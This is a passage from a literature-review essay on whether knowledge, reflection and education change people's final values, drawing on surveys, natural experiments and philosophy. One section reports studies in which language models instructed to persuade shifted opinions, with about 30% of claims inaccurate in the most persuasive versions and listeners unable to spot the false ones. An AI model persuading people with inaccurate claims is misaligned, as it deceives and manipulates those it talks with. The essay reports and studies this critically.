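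The effect also shrank. Kuziemko and colleagues tried to contact 1,039 people a month later, and 145 completed the second survey. Among these people, the lesson had originally raised support for a higher estate tax by 34 points, but in the second survey the difference was 20 points, or 58% of the original effect. Kuziemko and colleagues nevertheless call the effect "virtually unchanged" in their introduction.

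### Facts about immigration

Americans overestimate how many immigrants live in their country. In one study described by Good Authority, a website where political scientists write about their research, people put the share at 28% when it was 12%. If their opposition to immigration came from this mistake, correcting it should reduce that opposition.

In four national surveys between 2006 and 2010, Hopkins, Sides and Citrin told randomly chosen people that about 12 in every 100 US residents were born abroad, then asked whether the country should admit more or fewer immigrants (*The Muted Consequences of Correct Information about Immigration*, 2016). Answers ran from 1 (a lot more) to 5 (a lot fewer). In 2006, people who guessed the number and then learned the truth averaged 3.74, compared with 3.51 for those who only guessed, so the correction seemed to have made them less welcoming. In 2008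 it had the opposite effect, lowering the average from 3.83 to 3.53. In the two 2010 surveys combined, people who learned the truth averaged 0.10 points higher, which could easily be chance. Even people whose guesses were furthest from the truth didn't clearly change their attitudes when corrected.

The published version of *The Muted Consequences of Correct Information about Immigration* covers seven experiments over 11 years and reaches the same conclusion. In one of them, according to Good Authority, people's estimates of the immigrant population fell by six points when they saw the correct figure and by 11 when the researchers explicitly corrected them, but their attitudes didn't change. Hopkins and colleagues suspect that many people form a view of immigrants for other reasons and then guess a number to match it. In *Why Does Corrective Information Have a Muted Effect on Immigration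 Attitudes?*, Rovelo, Hyde and Landgrave (2026) likewise found that correcting beliefs about how much Mexican immigrants use welfare had only a muted effect on attitudes.

These results don't show that people would keep their values however much they learned. Someone who worries about wages or crime has little reason to change her mind about immigration on learning that 12% of residents, not 28%, were born abroad. Good Authority mentions another study in which a broader set of facts, including how well immigrants do economically and learn the language, increased support for immigration.

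Attitudes can follow beliefs closely when the beliefs concern something people care about. In one experiment in the review by Haaland and colleagues, people read research showing that low-skilled immigration doesn't harm other workers' job prospects. They became 0.17 standard deviations more optimistic about its effects on jobs, and 0.14 more supportive of it. Their support plausibly rose because they already cared about jobs. In another experiment, people learned that a poor child's chance of escaping poverty was lower than they had thought. They raised their estimate of the chance of staying poor by almost ten percentage points, but on average their views on policy hardly changed.

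The effect of new information on people's beliefs also fades. In one study, people who were given a professional forecast of how likely a recession was moved their own estimates 32% of the way towards it at first, but two weeks later that shift had shrunk to 13%. We can't learn much about the lasting effects of knowledge from an experiment if people soon lose most of what they learned.

### Conversations packed with facts

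Conversations with AI systems can give people many more facts. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) asked 76,977 British adults how strongly they agreed with a political statement, on a scale from 0 to 100. Most then discussed it with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and covered 707 issues in all. On average across versions of the experiment, people moved 9.4 points towards the model's position.

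The researchers told the models to use different strategies. Providing plenty of facts and evidence worked best, moving people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was told only to be as persuasive as possible. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Moral reframing, which presents a policy as serving values the listener already holds, worked less well than the simple instruction to be persuasive. People therefore seem to have changed their minds largely because their beliefs about the issue changed, so these results are only weak evidence that their values changed.

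Some of what participants came to believe was false. Overall, 81% of the models' claims were mostly accurate, but in the most persuasive versions of the experiment about 30% were inaccurate. These experiments therefore measure the effect of hearing many claims, only some of which added to what people knew.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders, including champion debaters. The AI systems were more persuasive and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited the AI systems to the length and speed of human messages, the systems made about 12 claims and were no more persuasive than debaters who had practised against the AI. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and listeners mostly could not tell which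 claims were false.

This study also followed people for much longer than most studies do. Five to ten months after their conversations, 2,782 people rated the same statements again. Among them, the effect of talking to an AI system had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of talking to a human had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, statistically indistinguishable from zero. In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to one model, GPT-4o, remained after a month.

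Changes in behaviour were short-lived too. In the 2026 study, people could give some or all of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking to an AI system beforehand raised the average gift by 21 pence compared with an unrelated chat, and talking to a professional fundraiser raised it by about seven pence. Neither effect was detectable when people made a new donation decision about four and a half months later. Someone who had come to care more about poor children for their own sake would probably still have been more generous. So the conversations probably affected what people thought a donation would achieve, or their willingness to give at that moment, more than what they cared about in the long run.

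Even when opinions and behaviour both change, they may change for different reasons. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that conversations with AI systems raised the share of people who signed a real petition by more than ten percentage points. But the conversations that changed attitudes most were not especially effective at getting people to sign. Learning something new was strongly associated with changes in attitude but not in behaviour. If the conversations had worked mainly by giving people new final values, those values should have affected both attitudes and behaviour.

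### Moral judgements and value questionnaires

A few recent experiments measure something closer to values. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate on a nine-point scale how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. A chatbot then tried to make them harsher about acts they had rated below the middle of the scale and more lenient about acts they had rated above it. The average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4 for the first group of acts and fell from 7.5 to 7.1 for the second. Both changes were still there two weeks later. Ratings didn't change after conversations with a chatbot that avoided moral topics.

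Despite the paper's title, these are verdicts on particular acts. Someone can become more lenient towards the manager because the chatbot suggests that the relative needed the job, and still value fairness and family as much as before. The chatbot also moved people's verdicts in whichever direction it was instructed to. This shows that persuasion can change moral verdicts, but not that knowledge would push them in any particular direction.

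In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) measured values directly with a questionnaire from the same tradition as the Schwartz Value Survey. Respondents read short descriptions of what matters to someone and rate from 1 to 6 how much that person is like them. The answers show how much weight respondents give to personal aims, such as achievement, power and independence, relative to social ones, such as security, tradition and helping others.

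In the experiment, 200 Americans each gave written advice on three real dilemmas. One was about whether to accept a better-paid job in another city when your partner doesn't want to move. Before advising on the second dilemma, 150 discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The models were told to help people think without recommending anything or promoting any values. The other 50 read a fixed text, written by AI, that restated the considerations in the dilemma.

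After the conversations, people put 0.31 to 0.43 points more weight on personal aims than those who only read the text. This difference was 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations, about twice the difference in openness associated with 15 extra IQ points. The conversations took about four minutes longer than reading, so the extra time may have contributed to the difference. After the third dilemma, for which nobody had help from an AI system, the difference had almost disappeared.

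Rahman and colleagues distinguish a person's lasting values from the priorities on her mind at a given moment. Someone who has just spent ten minutes thinking about careers may rate ambition highly, then return to her usual answers once her attention moves on. A change in questionnaire answers is therefore poor evidence of a change in final values unless it lasts.

Some changes last longer. Rahman and colleagues cite a review of 25 experiments designed to change people's values, which had small to medium effects. The effect of one 30-minute session was still detectable four weeks later. But these experiments used methods such as naming a value and asking people for reasons to hold it, or making them dissatisfied with their present priorities, so they don't show that learning about the world would change people's values.

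### Arguments about eating meat

A good moral argument should be a better test of the rationalist view than facts about taxes. In *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (2020), Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes to study the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. The students read an article, could watch a video, and then discussed the topic in small groups for 50 minutes. Afterwards, 43% of the meat group agreed that eating meat from factory farms is unethical, compared with 29% of the charity group.

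The researchers also obtained 13,642 receipts from campus restaurants, covering 495 of the students. Before the class, 52% of purchases costing at least $4.99 contained meat in both groups. Afterwards, the figure fell to 45% among students who had studied meat and stayed at 52% among the others. The receipts are much better evidence than a survey because they record what students bought with their own money. But the researchers couldn't tell which part of the teaching was responsible, and a separate test with food vouchers found no detectable effect.

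In *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (2023), the same three philosophers taught the topic to another 730 students. All of them read an argument by the American philosopher James Rachels, which runs roughly as follows:

1. It is wrong to cause pain without a good enough reason.
2. Factory farms cause animals a great deal of pain.
3. Enjoying the taste of meat is not a good enough reason for it.
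4. So it is wrong to support factory farming by buying its meat.

The share who agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37% to 54%. Among the 113 students whose receipts the researchers could obtain, meat fell from 51% to 42% of purchases of at least $4.99, while its share stayed constant among 226 students who hadn't taken the lesson. The researchers didn't assign students to these two groups at random, so the first study is better evidence that the teaching caused the change.

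The researchers chose at random which students would also watch a film with footage from factory farms. The film made no detectable difference to the students' opinions, although it may have reduced their meat purchases a little further. Brandt might have expected a large difference, because he thought that facts change desires most when people imagine them vividly.

These studies show that an argument can change what people do as well as what they say. But Rachels starts from a principle that nearly everyone already accepts and argues that it applies to eating meat. A student who already disliked causing needless pain could stop buying burgers without coming to value anything new for its own sake. Another student, who had never thought about pigs, might come to care about them for their own sake. That would change her final values, but it would extend her existing concern about suffering,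 much as Hubin's two people extended their concern from friends to strangers. Neither student would have to care less about her friends, her health or the truth.

After the second class, almost half of the students still didn't agree that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical. Some may have rejected the third step, and others may have cared too little about animals for the conclusion to matter. The discussion also lasted only an hour, while professional ethicists spend years on moral philosophy.

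### A weekend of deliberation

Deliberative polls give people much more time. In September 2019, more than 500 registered voters from across the United States spent a long weekend near Dallas, Texas, at an event called "America in One Room". They read balanced briefing materials, discussed immigration, the economy, health care, foreign policy and the environment in small groups with moderators, and questioned experts and politicians. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (James Fishkin, Alice Siu and colleagues, 2021) compared participants' answers before and after the event with those of people who hadn't attended.

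Some opinions changed a lot. Among Republicans, support for making undocumented immigrants return home before applying to live in the United States fell from about 80% to 40%. Among Democrats, support for giving every newborn a government bond fell from about 60% to 20%. Republicans and Democrats moved closer together on most of the proposals that had divided them most, and came to feel more warmly towards each other.

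Changes this large are strong evidence that people's political opinions aren't fixed. But the weekend combined new facts, extra time, other people's arguments and the company of strangers from the other party, so it is hard to tell which of these changed people's minds. A Republican might have changed his mind because he learned what mass removal would cost, or because he liked the immigrant's daughter in his group. The second explanation would support the radical-change hypothesis only if getting to know her taught him something that changed what he wanted for its own sake.

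The questions were also about policies, so a Democrat who stopped supporting the bonds may just have decided that the money would help poor children more if the government spent it on schools.

Kuziemko and colleagues describe an earlier deliberative weekend in which British participants discussed crime and prisons with experts. Its effects had disappeared ten months later. The effects of another experiment, on campaign finance, disappeared within ten days. "America in One Room" seems to have had a more lasting effect on some behaviour. Fishkin and colleagues later reported that participants still voted differently from the comparison group about a year afterwards, and attributed this to greater political engagement. People can become more interested in politics without reordering their other values, though they could also come to value political engagement for its own sake.

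### Revising choices that break accepted rules

In *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022), the economists Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck studied what people do when they see that they have contradicted themselves. They first asked people which general rules they wanted their decisions to follow, then had them choose between lotteries with real money at stake. If someone's choices broke a rule she had accepted, the researchers showed her the conflict and let her change her choices, give up the rule or leave both as they were.

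One rule of this kind is that if you prefer A to B and B to C, you should prefer A to C. Another is that you should ignore whatever two options have in common. For example, if two lotteries both pay $10 when a coin lands heads, your choice should depend only on what they pay on tails. People can easily break rules like these even when they accept them, especially when the numbers are complicated.

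Most people wanted to follow the rules, but many broke them. When they saw the conflict, they changed their choices to fit the rules more often than they gave up the rules. Many of the original choices were therefore mistakes by the people's own standards.

In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (2020), Daniel Benjamin, Mark Fontana and Miles Kimball used a similar method with 596 Cornell University students, who made hypothetical choices about investing for retirement. The researchers showed the students which of their choices conflicted and broke each conflict into steps small enough to be obvious. When the students reconsidered, their choices fitted almost all of the standard rules better. The exception was a rule related to regret, which suggests that the students weren't simply agreeing with everything the researchers showed them.

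These experiments isolate the effect of careful thought better than a weekend of deliberation does, because people receive no new facts about the world and meet nobody from a rival party. They show that thinking can change people's choices, often bringing them into line with a general principle those people already accept. This is a small version of the search for coherence that Smith thought could change people's final desires. But someone who picks a different lottery has changed her mind about which risks are worth taking to get money, and she still wants the money for the same purposes.

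If people revise their moral choices in the same way, reflection will tend to preserve their general values and change the particular preferences that conflict with them. It could still change a final value if two things a person wants for their own sake conflict. Moral principles are also harder to follow than rules about lotteries. For example, a student can accept Rachels's principle and his conclusion, notice that her usual lunch violates them, and still order it.

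### The size of the dose

A few slides, a 14-minute conversation or even a weekend of discussion adds very little to what an adult already knows and doesn't make her more intelligent. The radical-change hypothesis is about much larger gains in knowledge and intelligence. Most of its supporters wouldn't expect such brief interventions to make people stop valuing friendship, for example. So the fact that people kept their final values in these experiments is only weak evidence against the hypothesis, although it would have been strong evidence for it if those values had been replaced.

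We can't reliably estimate the effect of far more information by multiplying these effects. If each checkable claim moved someone by 0.3 points, 400 claims would move them by 120 points on a 100-point scale, which is impossible. In the 2026 study, about three times as many claims was associated with about four extra points of persuasion. If every further tripling also added four points, a thousand times as many claims would add about 25. But nobody has tested this, and people don't normally learn by hearing 37,000 claims in favour of one policy.

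A better experiment would give randomly chosen people several years of broad teaching, without trying to persuade them of a particular view. Before the teaching began, they would rank their final values and answer questions that hold the facts fixed, such as whether they would support an estate tax that fell on their own family. Researchers would ask the same questions years after the teaching ended and compare the answers with those of people who had spent as much time in similar company but learned much less. Such an experiment would be expensive, and it would be hard to justify keeping people ignorant for years to complete it.

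## Studies of schooling, expertise and changed worldviews

Most adults in rich countries have spent at least ten years at school, where they learned far more than anyone could in a weekend of discussion. Schooling also raises scores on intelligence tests, so it provides some of both the knowledge and the intelligence that the radical-change hypothesis is about. But children who stay at school longer also spend time with different people and tend to get better jobs, and either could change their values regardless of what they learned.

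### How much schooling raises intelligence

Clever children tend to stay in education longer, so comparing people who left at 16 with people who left at 21 exaggerates how much education raises intelligence. *How much does education improve intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018) combined 42 data sets covering 615,812 people, all from studies that dealt with this problem in one of three ways.

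| Method | Who is compared | Gain per extra year |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier test scores | People with similar scores when young but different amounts of education | 1.2 IQ points |
| Changes in the law | People who had to stay at school longer and people who could leave sooner | 2.1 IQ points |
| Cut-off dates for starting school | Children of almost the same age, some of whom started a year earlier | 5.2 IQ points |

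The gain of 5.2 points comes from children tested at about age ten, and many of the tests covered arithmetic and other subjects that schools teach directly. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found no studies that checked whether this gain lasts into adulthood. The smaller gains seem to last, since they were still detectable in people over 70.

The estimate of 1.2 points may be too high. Suppose two boys both score 110 at age ten, but one was ill that day and would normally score 115. He is more likely to go to university, and he will probably also score higher as an adult, so the estimate attributes to university an advantage he already had. Eriksson, Sorjonen and colleagues (2024), in *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect*, corrected for such measurement errors in data on British people born in 1970. The effect fell to 0.4 points per year of higher education,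 though the adult test in these data measured only numeracy.

It is also unclear whether the gains add up over many years, and whether schooling improves reasoning in general or only particular skills. Even on generous assumptions, a few more years of education raise intelligence only a tiny amount compared with the gain a posthuman would have. The gain in knowledge is larger, so studies of schooling mainly test how more knowledge affects values.

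### School-leaving laws and religion

When a government raises the school-leaving age, children's birth dates determine who has to stay longer. In Quebec, a boy who turned 14 in 1960 could leave school before he turned 15, but after the province changed the law, a boy who turned 14 a year later could not. The two year groups had similar families and talents on average, so if their attitudes differ decades later, the extra schooling is a likely cause. Researchers call this a natural experiment because the law assigns the extra schooling roughly at random.

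Hungerman (2013), in *The Effect of Education on Religion*, studied this law and similar ones in other Canadian provinces, using census answers from 755,386 people. Most children in Quebec were staying in school anyway, so the law raised average schooling by only about 0.2 years. It also raised the share of people who later reported having no religion by about one percentage point, which implies about five points for each extra year of school. When Hungerman combined the provinces and allowed for their separate trends, he estimated between 4.4 and 5.7 points. That effect is large compared with the 8.5% of people in the sample who had no religion.

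In a simple comparison using the same data, more educated Canadians are instead more likely to have a religion. Hungerman suggests that people who enjoy community life, for example, may both stay at school longer and be keener to join a church. Leaving out Quebec, which was changing in many other ways in the 1960s, gives an estimate of 4.7 points, so the result doesn't depend on that one province.

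People can stop identifying with a religion without losing their religious beliefs. But Mocan and Pogorelova (2014), in *Compulsory Schooling Laws and Formation of Beliefs*, found that longer compulsory schooling in Europe also made people less likely to pray, believe in lucky charms or take horoscopes into account. Prayer is often private, so social pressure is a less obvious explanation for a fall in prayer than for a fall in churchgoing.

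These findings are some of the best evidence that education changes people's view of the world, but they are weaker evidence that it changes what people want for its own sake. A woman who throws away her lucky charm still wants her exam to go well. Someone who loses her faith may also lose a final value, as the nun might, but the census didn't measure that.

### School-leaving laws and concern for outsiders

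Attitudes to immigrants are closer to final values, because they partly reflect how much people care about outsiders. In *Education and Anti-Immigration Attitudes*, Cavaille and Marshall (2018) studied six compulsory schooling reforms in Denmark, France, Great Britain, the Netherlands and Sweden. Among people who stayed in school because of the reforms, an extra year substantially reduced opposition to immigration, the belief that immigrants make a country a worse place to live, and sympathy for far-right parties.

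Other reforms had less clear effects. Feng (2024), in *Triangulating the Relationship Between Education and Attitudes Toward Immigration*, found no clear effect of a Swedish reform, although the sample of 3,755 people may have been too small to detect one. Feng also cites a study of a Norwegian reform that found no effect on attitudes to immigration. Scott (2022), in *Does university make you more liberal?*, notes that raising the school-leaving age by a year usually adds only about four months to the average person's schooling. These studies therefore mostly show the effect on teenagers who would otherwise have left as soon as they could, and who may respond differently from keener students.

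Schooling might make people more welcoming to immigrants for several reasons. Haftel and Solodoch found that school reforms in 21 countries increased support for the United Nations, and they distinguish three possible explanations: economic self-interest, socialisation into cosmopolitan values, and information about the world. The same explanations could apply to immigration. Someone with more schooling may get a job that immigrants are unlikely to compete for. She would then oppose immigration less because it threatens her less, though she would want a secure job as much as before.

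*The Effect of Education on Support for International Trade* reports that school reforms in 18 countries made people more favourable to free trade. Data on what schools taught suggest that this was largely because schooling made people more tolerant and less worried that globalisation threatened their culture. There was little sign that the effect depended on who gained or lost financially, so self-interest doesn't seem to explain it.

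But a school can make a child more tolerant in different ways. She might learn what her Muslim neighbours believe and find that she had been wrong to fear them. Or she might notice that her teachers praise tolerant remarks and frown at hostile ones. The radical-change hypothesis covers the first kind of influence but not the second, and knowing which lessons she was taught isn't enough to tell them apart.

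Sweden's school reform also shows that a deliberate attempt to teach values can achieve little. Between 1949 and 1962, Swedish municipalities began replacing seven- or eight-year schools with nine-year ones. The new schools stopped separating abler pupils from the rest, and their curriculum stressed democracy, critical thinking and solidarity with people beyond the family and the nation. In *Does Education Foster Civic-Minded Citizens?*, Almén, Elinder and colleagues (2025) used official records covering 1.2 million people to test whether those who attended the new schools were more likely to vote, give to charity or donate blood. The estimates were precise and close to zero, and the few statistically significant ones were slightly negative.

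This result is stronger evidence against the hypothesis than a survey would be, because the records show what people did over decades. A lasting increase in concern for strangers should have led to more gifts or blood donations. But the reform added only about 0.3 years to the average person's schooling, so the result is mostly evidence about what schools taught, and hardly any about the effect of knowing vastly more. People can also become more tolerant of strangers without giving them anything.

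### Following the same people through university

University offers more knowledge than an extra year of school, but no law makes people go, so Scott studied how the same people changed over time. The data came from the 1970 British Cohort Study, which has followed people born in one week of April 1970 and measured their political values at ages 16, 26, 30 and 42. Scott compared how much graduates changed after getting a degree with how much other people changed over the same years. Genes and childhood home are the same before and after university, so they can't explain the difference in how much the two groups changed unless their influence grew with age.

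| Value | Example of a statement people rated | Effect of a degree, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Authoritarianism | The death penalty is right for some crimes | About −0.3 |
| Racial prejudice | I wouldn't mind my child going to a school where half the pupils were of another race | About −0.15 |
| Right-wing economic views | The government should redistribute income to the less well off | +0.15 to +0.35 |

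If authoritarianism follows a bell curve, a fall of 0.3 standard deviations would take someone from the middle of the population to a point where 62% of people were more authoritarian. This change is real and appears to last until at least age 42, but it isn't large and concerns only one part of what a person cares about. Some graduates may also have turned against the death penalty only because they came to think it doesn't deter murder.

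The move to the right on economics seems to count against the idea that knowledge steadily makes people more generous. One explanation is that graduates earn more and so have less to gain from redistribution. Scott cites a study by Surridge in which the gap between graduates and others on economic questions was much smaller among people with similar incomes and occupations. Another explanation is that students are influenced by the students around them. Scott also cites research in which American students at colleges with many rich students moved to the right while they were there. In both explanations, something other than learning changed the students' views.

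Scott suspects that socialisation explains more of the effect than later life does, because most of the change had happened by 26 and values were fairly stable after that. But the timing is also consistent with learning, since students stop attending lectures when they graduate. Simon, Devine and Furlong (2025) observe in *What drives the link between university study and attitudinal change?* that little is known about why a degree makes students more socially liberal. Students of the humanities and social sciences seem to become more liberal than other students, which could be because of what they read or because they have different friends.

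Greater intelligence is unlikely to be the main reason for the effect Scott found. At 0.4 to 1.2 IQ points per year of education, a three-year degree would add 1.2 to 3.6 points. Edwards and colleagues found that people whose IQ was 15 points higher than their brother's or sister's were 0.35 standard deviations less authoritarian. At that rate, even 3.6 points would reduce authoritarianism by only about 0.08 standard deviations, little more than a quarter of Scott's estimate.

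Comparisons within families also suggest that a degree changes people less than it seems to. *Demystifying the link between higher education and liberal values* (2022) compares British siblings with and without degrees, and its estimate of a degree's effect on cultural attitudes is at least 70% smaller than conventional comparisons give. Family background therefore explains most of the apparent effect of university.

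Feng compared 922 pairs of identical Swedish twins, who share both genes and upbringing. The twin with more education was slightly more favourable to immigration, but much of the usual link between education and these attitudes came from things the twins had in common. Feng also studied 1,584 pairs of fraternal twins, whose genes differ. Genetic variants that predict staying in education seemed to affect attitudes to immigration mostly through something other than the education people got.

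Education probably makes people somewhat more tolerant. This supports the claim that years of learning can change values a little, but over the same years, the twins and siblings with less education had values much like those of the ones with more.

### People who study ethics for a living

If reflection transforms what people want, the change ought to be visible in professors of ethics, who have spent decades on moral arguments. In *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2014), Eric Schwitzgebel and the philosopher Joshua Rust surveyed 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors of other subjects in the United States. They asked about voting, charity, blood donation, keeping in touch with one's mother and other matters. On some of these topics, they also checked the answers against behaviour, for example by looking up voting records and sending emails that appeared to come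 from students.

Ethicists held stricter views on some issues, but they did not behave clearly better than both of the other groups on any of them. The gap between their views and their behavior was widest on eating meat.

| Group | Thought it bad to eat the meat of mammals regularly | Ate some at their last evening meal |
|---|---|---|
| Ethicists | 60% | 37% |
| Other philosophers | 45% | 33% |
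| Professors of other subjects | 19% | 45% |

Ethicists were 41 percentage points more likely than professors outside philosophy to think eating meat was bad, but only eight points less likely to have eaten it. Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner repeated the study with 417 professors in German-speaking countries in 2019. They also found that ethicists behaved no better on most issues, though their ethicists did report eating less meat.

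An ethicist who condemns factory farming but still eats beef may have changed her opinion about what is right without changing how much she cares about cows. If so, reflection hasn't given her a new final value. Or she may care about cows but find beef hard to resist, just as people who care about their health go on smoking. Reflection may then have given her a new final value that is too weak to change what she eats. Neither looks like a radical change, although the meat-ethics classes show that an argument can sometimes affect what people eat.

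Decades of reflection haven't made philosophers agree either. David Bourget and David Chalmers describe the answers of 1,785 philosophers to the 2020 PhilPapers survey in *Philosophers on Philosophy* (2023). People could choose more than one answer or merely lean towards one. On the main theories of right and wrong:

- 37% favoured virtue ethics, which starts from what makes a good character.
- 32% favoured deontology, on which some acts are wrong even when they would do more good than harm.
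- 31% favoured consequentialism, which judges acts by their results.

They were also divided on whether eating meat is acceptable and on whether there are moral facts, with 62% favouring realism and 26% anti-realism. This is evidence against convergence, at least at the level of reflection humans have reached, but much weaker evidence about whether values change.

Philosophers can also disagree about theory while wanting much the same things. In the survey, about 77% said they would not enter an "experience machine" that would give them a lifetime of wonderful but unreal experiences, and 13% said they would. Most philosophers evidently want real friends and real achievements as well as pleasure, as one would expect of people who had never studied philosophy. They disagreed seriously about whether they would choose to be immortal, a question that matters to nearly everyone, with 45% saying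 yes and 41% saying no. But nobody knows how the same people would have answered before they studied philosophy.

Self-selection makes all this evidence hard to interpret. In the first PhilPapers survey, in 2009, about 72% of specialists in the philosophy of religion accepted or leaned towards belief in God, compared with about 15% of philosophers overall. The arguments may have persuaded them, but it seems more likely that religious people choose to study religion. Similarly, students already upset by slaughterhouses may be drawn to ethics, which would make studying ethics seem to change people's values more than it does. The bias could also go the other way, if people take up ethics because they find it hard to behave well. To separate these possibilities, researchers would have to follow students from before their first philosophy class until some of them became professors.

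The evidence from philosophers counts only moderately against the hypothesis. It covers far more reflection than any experiment, yet it can't isolate the effect of that reflection. It also concerns people of roughly normal human intelligence, who may have missed arguments that a much more intelligent mind would find.

### Giving up the idea of a self

Learning something very basic about the world might change people's values more than years of argument about particular issues. Derek Parfit thought this had happened to him. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he argued that there is no deep fact about whether some future person will be you, beyond facts about your body, brain and experiences, although most people assume there is. In his view, a person is like a nation, which exists but consists only of its citizens, its territory and how they are related.

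Parfit wrote that his life had once seemed like a glass tunnel, through which he was moving faster every year towards darkness. When he changed his view, the walls of the tunnel disappeared. Other people seemed closer, and he cared more about their lives and worried less about his own death and the rest of his life.

This is the kind of case that would support the hypothesis. An argument about what people are seems to have weakened Parfit's concern for his own future, one of the strongest final values most people have, and strengthened his concern for everyone else. But this is one man's account of his own feelings, and he may have been unusually ready to be moved by philosophy. He also expected never to lose entirely the intuition that he had a deep self.

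Researchers can test the idea on more people by studying Tibetan Buddhist monks and nuns, whose tradition teaches that there is no lasting self. In *Death and the Self* (2018), Shaun Nichols, Nina Strohminger and colleagues compared them with lay Tibetans, lay Bhutanese Buddhists, Hindus and Westerners. The monks and nuns denied especially strongly that the self continues through time. Nichols and colleagues predicted that this belief would make them fear death less and be more generous, as Parfit's experience suggests.

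They found instead that the monastics feared death significantly more than any other group did. The monastics were also the least willing to give up some of their own life so that a stranger could live longer.

The study is good evidence that people can accept a radical claim about what they are and still want to live as much as anyone else. If the belief reliably had the effect Parfit described, it would be surprising to find the most fear among the people who held it most firmly. But the results don't show that denying the self makes people frightened or selfish. People who are frightened of death may be more likely to enter a monastery, and monastics spend a lot of time thinking about death, which could make it more vivid.

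A Buddhist could reply that the monastics hadn't fully absorbed the doctrine. Buddhist philosophers distinguish between rejecting the self in an argument and losing the inborn sense of having one, which may take many years of meditation. The monastics in the study were not long-term meditators. Perhaps people who had meditated for decades would fear death much less. But it would be hard to tell whether they had understood something the others hadn't or had trained themselves out of the fear, and the hypothesis covers only changes that come from understanding.

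### People who leave their religion

Losing a religion is a more common way for someone's picture of the world to change. In *Religious Residue* (2021), the psychologist Daryl Van Tongeren and colleagues compared people who belonged to a religion, had left one or had never had one. Their first study covered 3,071 people in the United States, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Hong Kong. A second, with 1,626 people, repeated it and added a measure of charitable giving. People who had left a religion tended to fall between the other two groups in how they thought, felt and behaved. In a third study, of 31,464 people, those who had left were still relatively likely to do things such as volunteer.

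Van Tongeren and colleagues call this a religious residue. It resembles the case of the nun who stops believing in God but goes on looking after the sick. If her kindness had depended entirely on her belief, it should have disappeared too. The size of this residue suggests that many people's values don't depend on the beliefs they would give as reasons for them.

The residue may fade with time. Another 2021 paper by Van Tongeren and colleagues, *Religious Identity and Morality*, looked at how much people care about matters such as loyalty, authority and purity in moral judgments. Former believers again fell between the religious and the never religious, and the longer ago they had left religion, the less they resembled believers. A supporter of the radical-change hypothesis could argue that values follow beliefs after a delay, so a study of recent leavers would miss most of the change.

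At least some of the fading has a simpler explanation. People who leave their church usually stop hearing sermons and see less of people who admire obedience and purity, so their values might drift even if they still believed the whole creed. Many people also leave because of a scandal, a marriage or a move to another town, without learning anything that bears on whether God exists, and some still believe in God afterwards. These studies therefore document a real change in people's lives but do little to isolate knowledge as its cause.

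Even if the residue faded completely, former believers would only come to resemble people who had never been religious. Those people may care less about purity and not at all about the will of God, but they still love their children, enjoy the company of friends and don't want to die.

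## Change over a lifetime and over a century

As people grow up, they become much more intelligent and knowledgeable, and what they want changes too. A five-year-old can't see why anyone would rather listen to a string quartet than jump on a bed. Supporters of the radical-change hypothesis often argue that we are like the five-year-old compared with our enhanced selves, so we should expect to want things we can't now imagine. The comparison supports the hypothesis only if adults and children want very different things for their own sake, and only if intelligence and knowledge explain the difference.

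### What children value

Psychologists have mostly studied children's values using the ten broad values behind the Schwartz Value Survey: kindness to people one knows, concern for everyone's welfare, independence, excitement, pleasure, achievement, power, security, conformity and tradition. In *Cross-cultural evidence of value structures and priorities in childhood* (2015), Döring, Schwartz and colleagues gave 3,088 children aged 7 to 11 a set of 20 pictures, each showing someone acting on one of these values. The children thought about how they would like to be and sorted the pictures by importance.

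In Germany, Italy, Poland, Bulgaria and the United States, children ranked caring about others highest, and power and achievement lowest, much as adults do in most countries. In New Zealand, independence, excitement and pleasure ranked slightly above caring about others, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Girls gave more weight than boys to caring about others and less to power and achievement. Women and men differ in the same way.

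Children learn a great deal between 7 and 11 and become able to solve much harder problems, yet age explained less than 1% of the variation in their priorities. If intelligence and knowledge were powerful causes of value change, age should have had a larger effect. Older children cared somewhat more about independence, excitement and pleasure (a correlation of 0.17 with age) and somewhat less about security, conformity and tradition (−0.15). How much they valued caring about others didn't change.

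This is some evidence against the hypothesis, but the samples weren't representative and included only 63 American children and 83 New Zealanders. Children who sort pictures in a classroom may also choose what their teachers praise. And because the researchers supplied the values, a child who cared most about something else couldn't show it.

According to *Value incoherence precedes value change*, children aged five to seven already organise values much as adults do, so those who care a lot about power tend to care less about helping others. This structure describes which values go together, and people who share it can still rank the values differently. The ten values also become more distinct as children approach adolescence. However, *Development of Intra-Individual Value Structures in Middle-Childhood* reports that individual children's values fit the adult pattern best at ages 9 and 10,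 and less well before and after.

Broad categories can also hide a lot of change. Sharing a biscuit and nursing a parent with dementia both count as kindness. Suppose a girl's ten favourite things at five include her mother, her brother, a toy rabbit, sweets, puddles, and being told she is clever. At 35 she may have lost interest in most of the list. But if we describe the same list as family, pleasure, play and approval, nearly all of it survives. Sweets and puddles were probably only ways of having fun, so losing interest in them isn't a change in her final values. But if she refused an identical new rabbit, she loved that particular one for its own sake, and she lost a final value when she stopped caring about it.

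Forecasts about posthuman values also depend on whether we mean particular things people value or more general ones. Someone who predicts radical change may be thinking of football or Mozart, while someone who predicts stability is thinking of fun and beauty.

### Why growing up is a poor test

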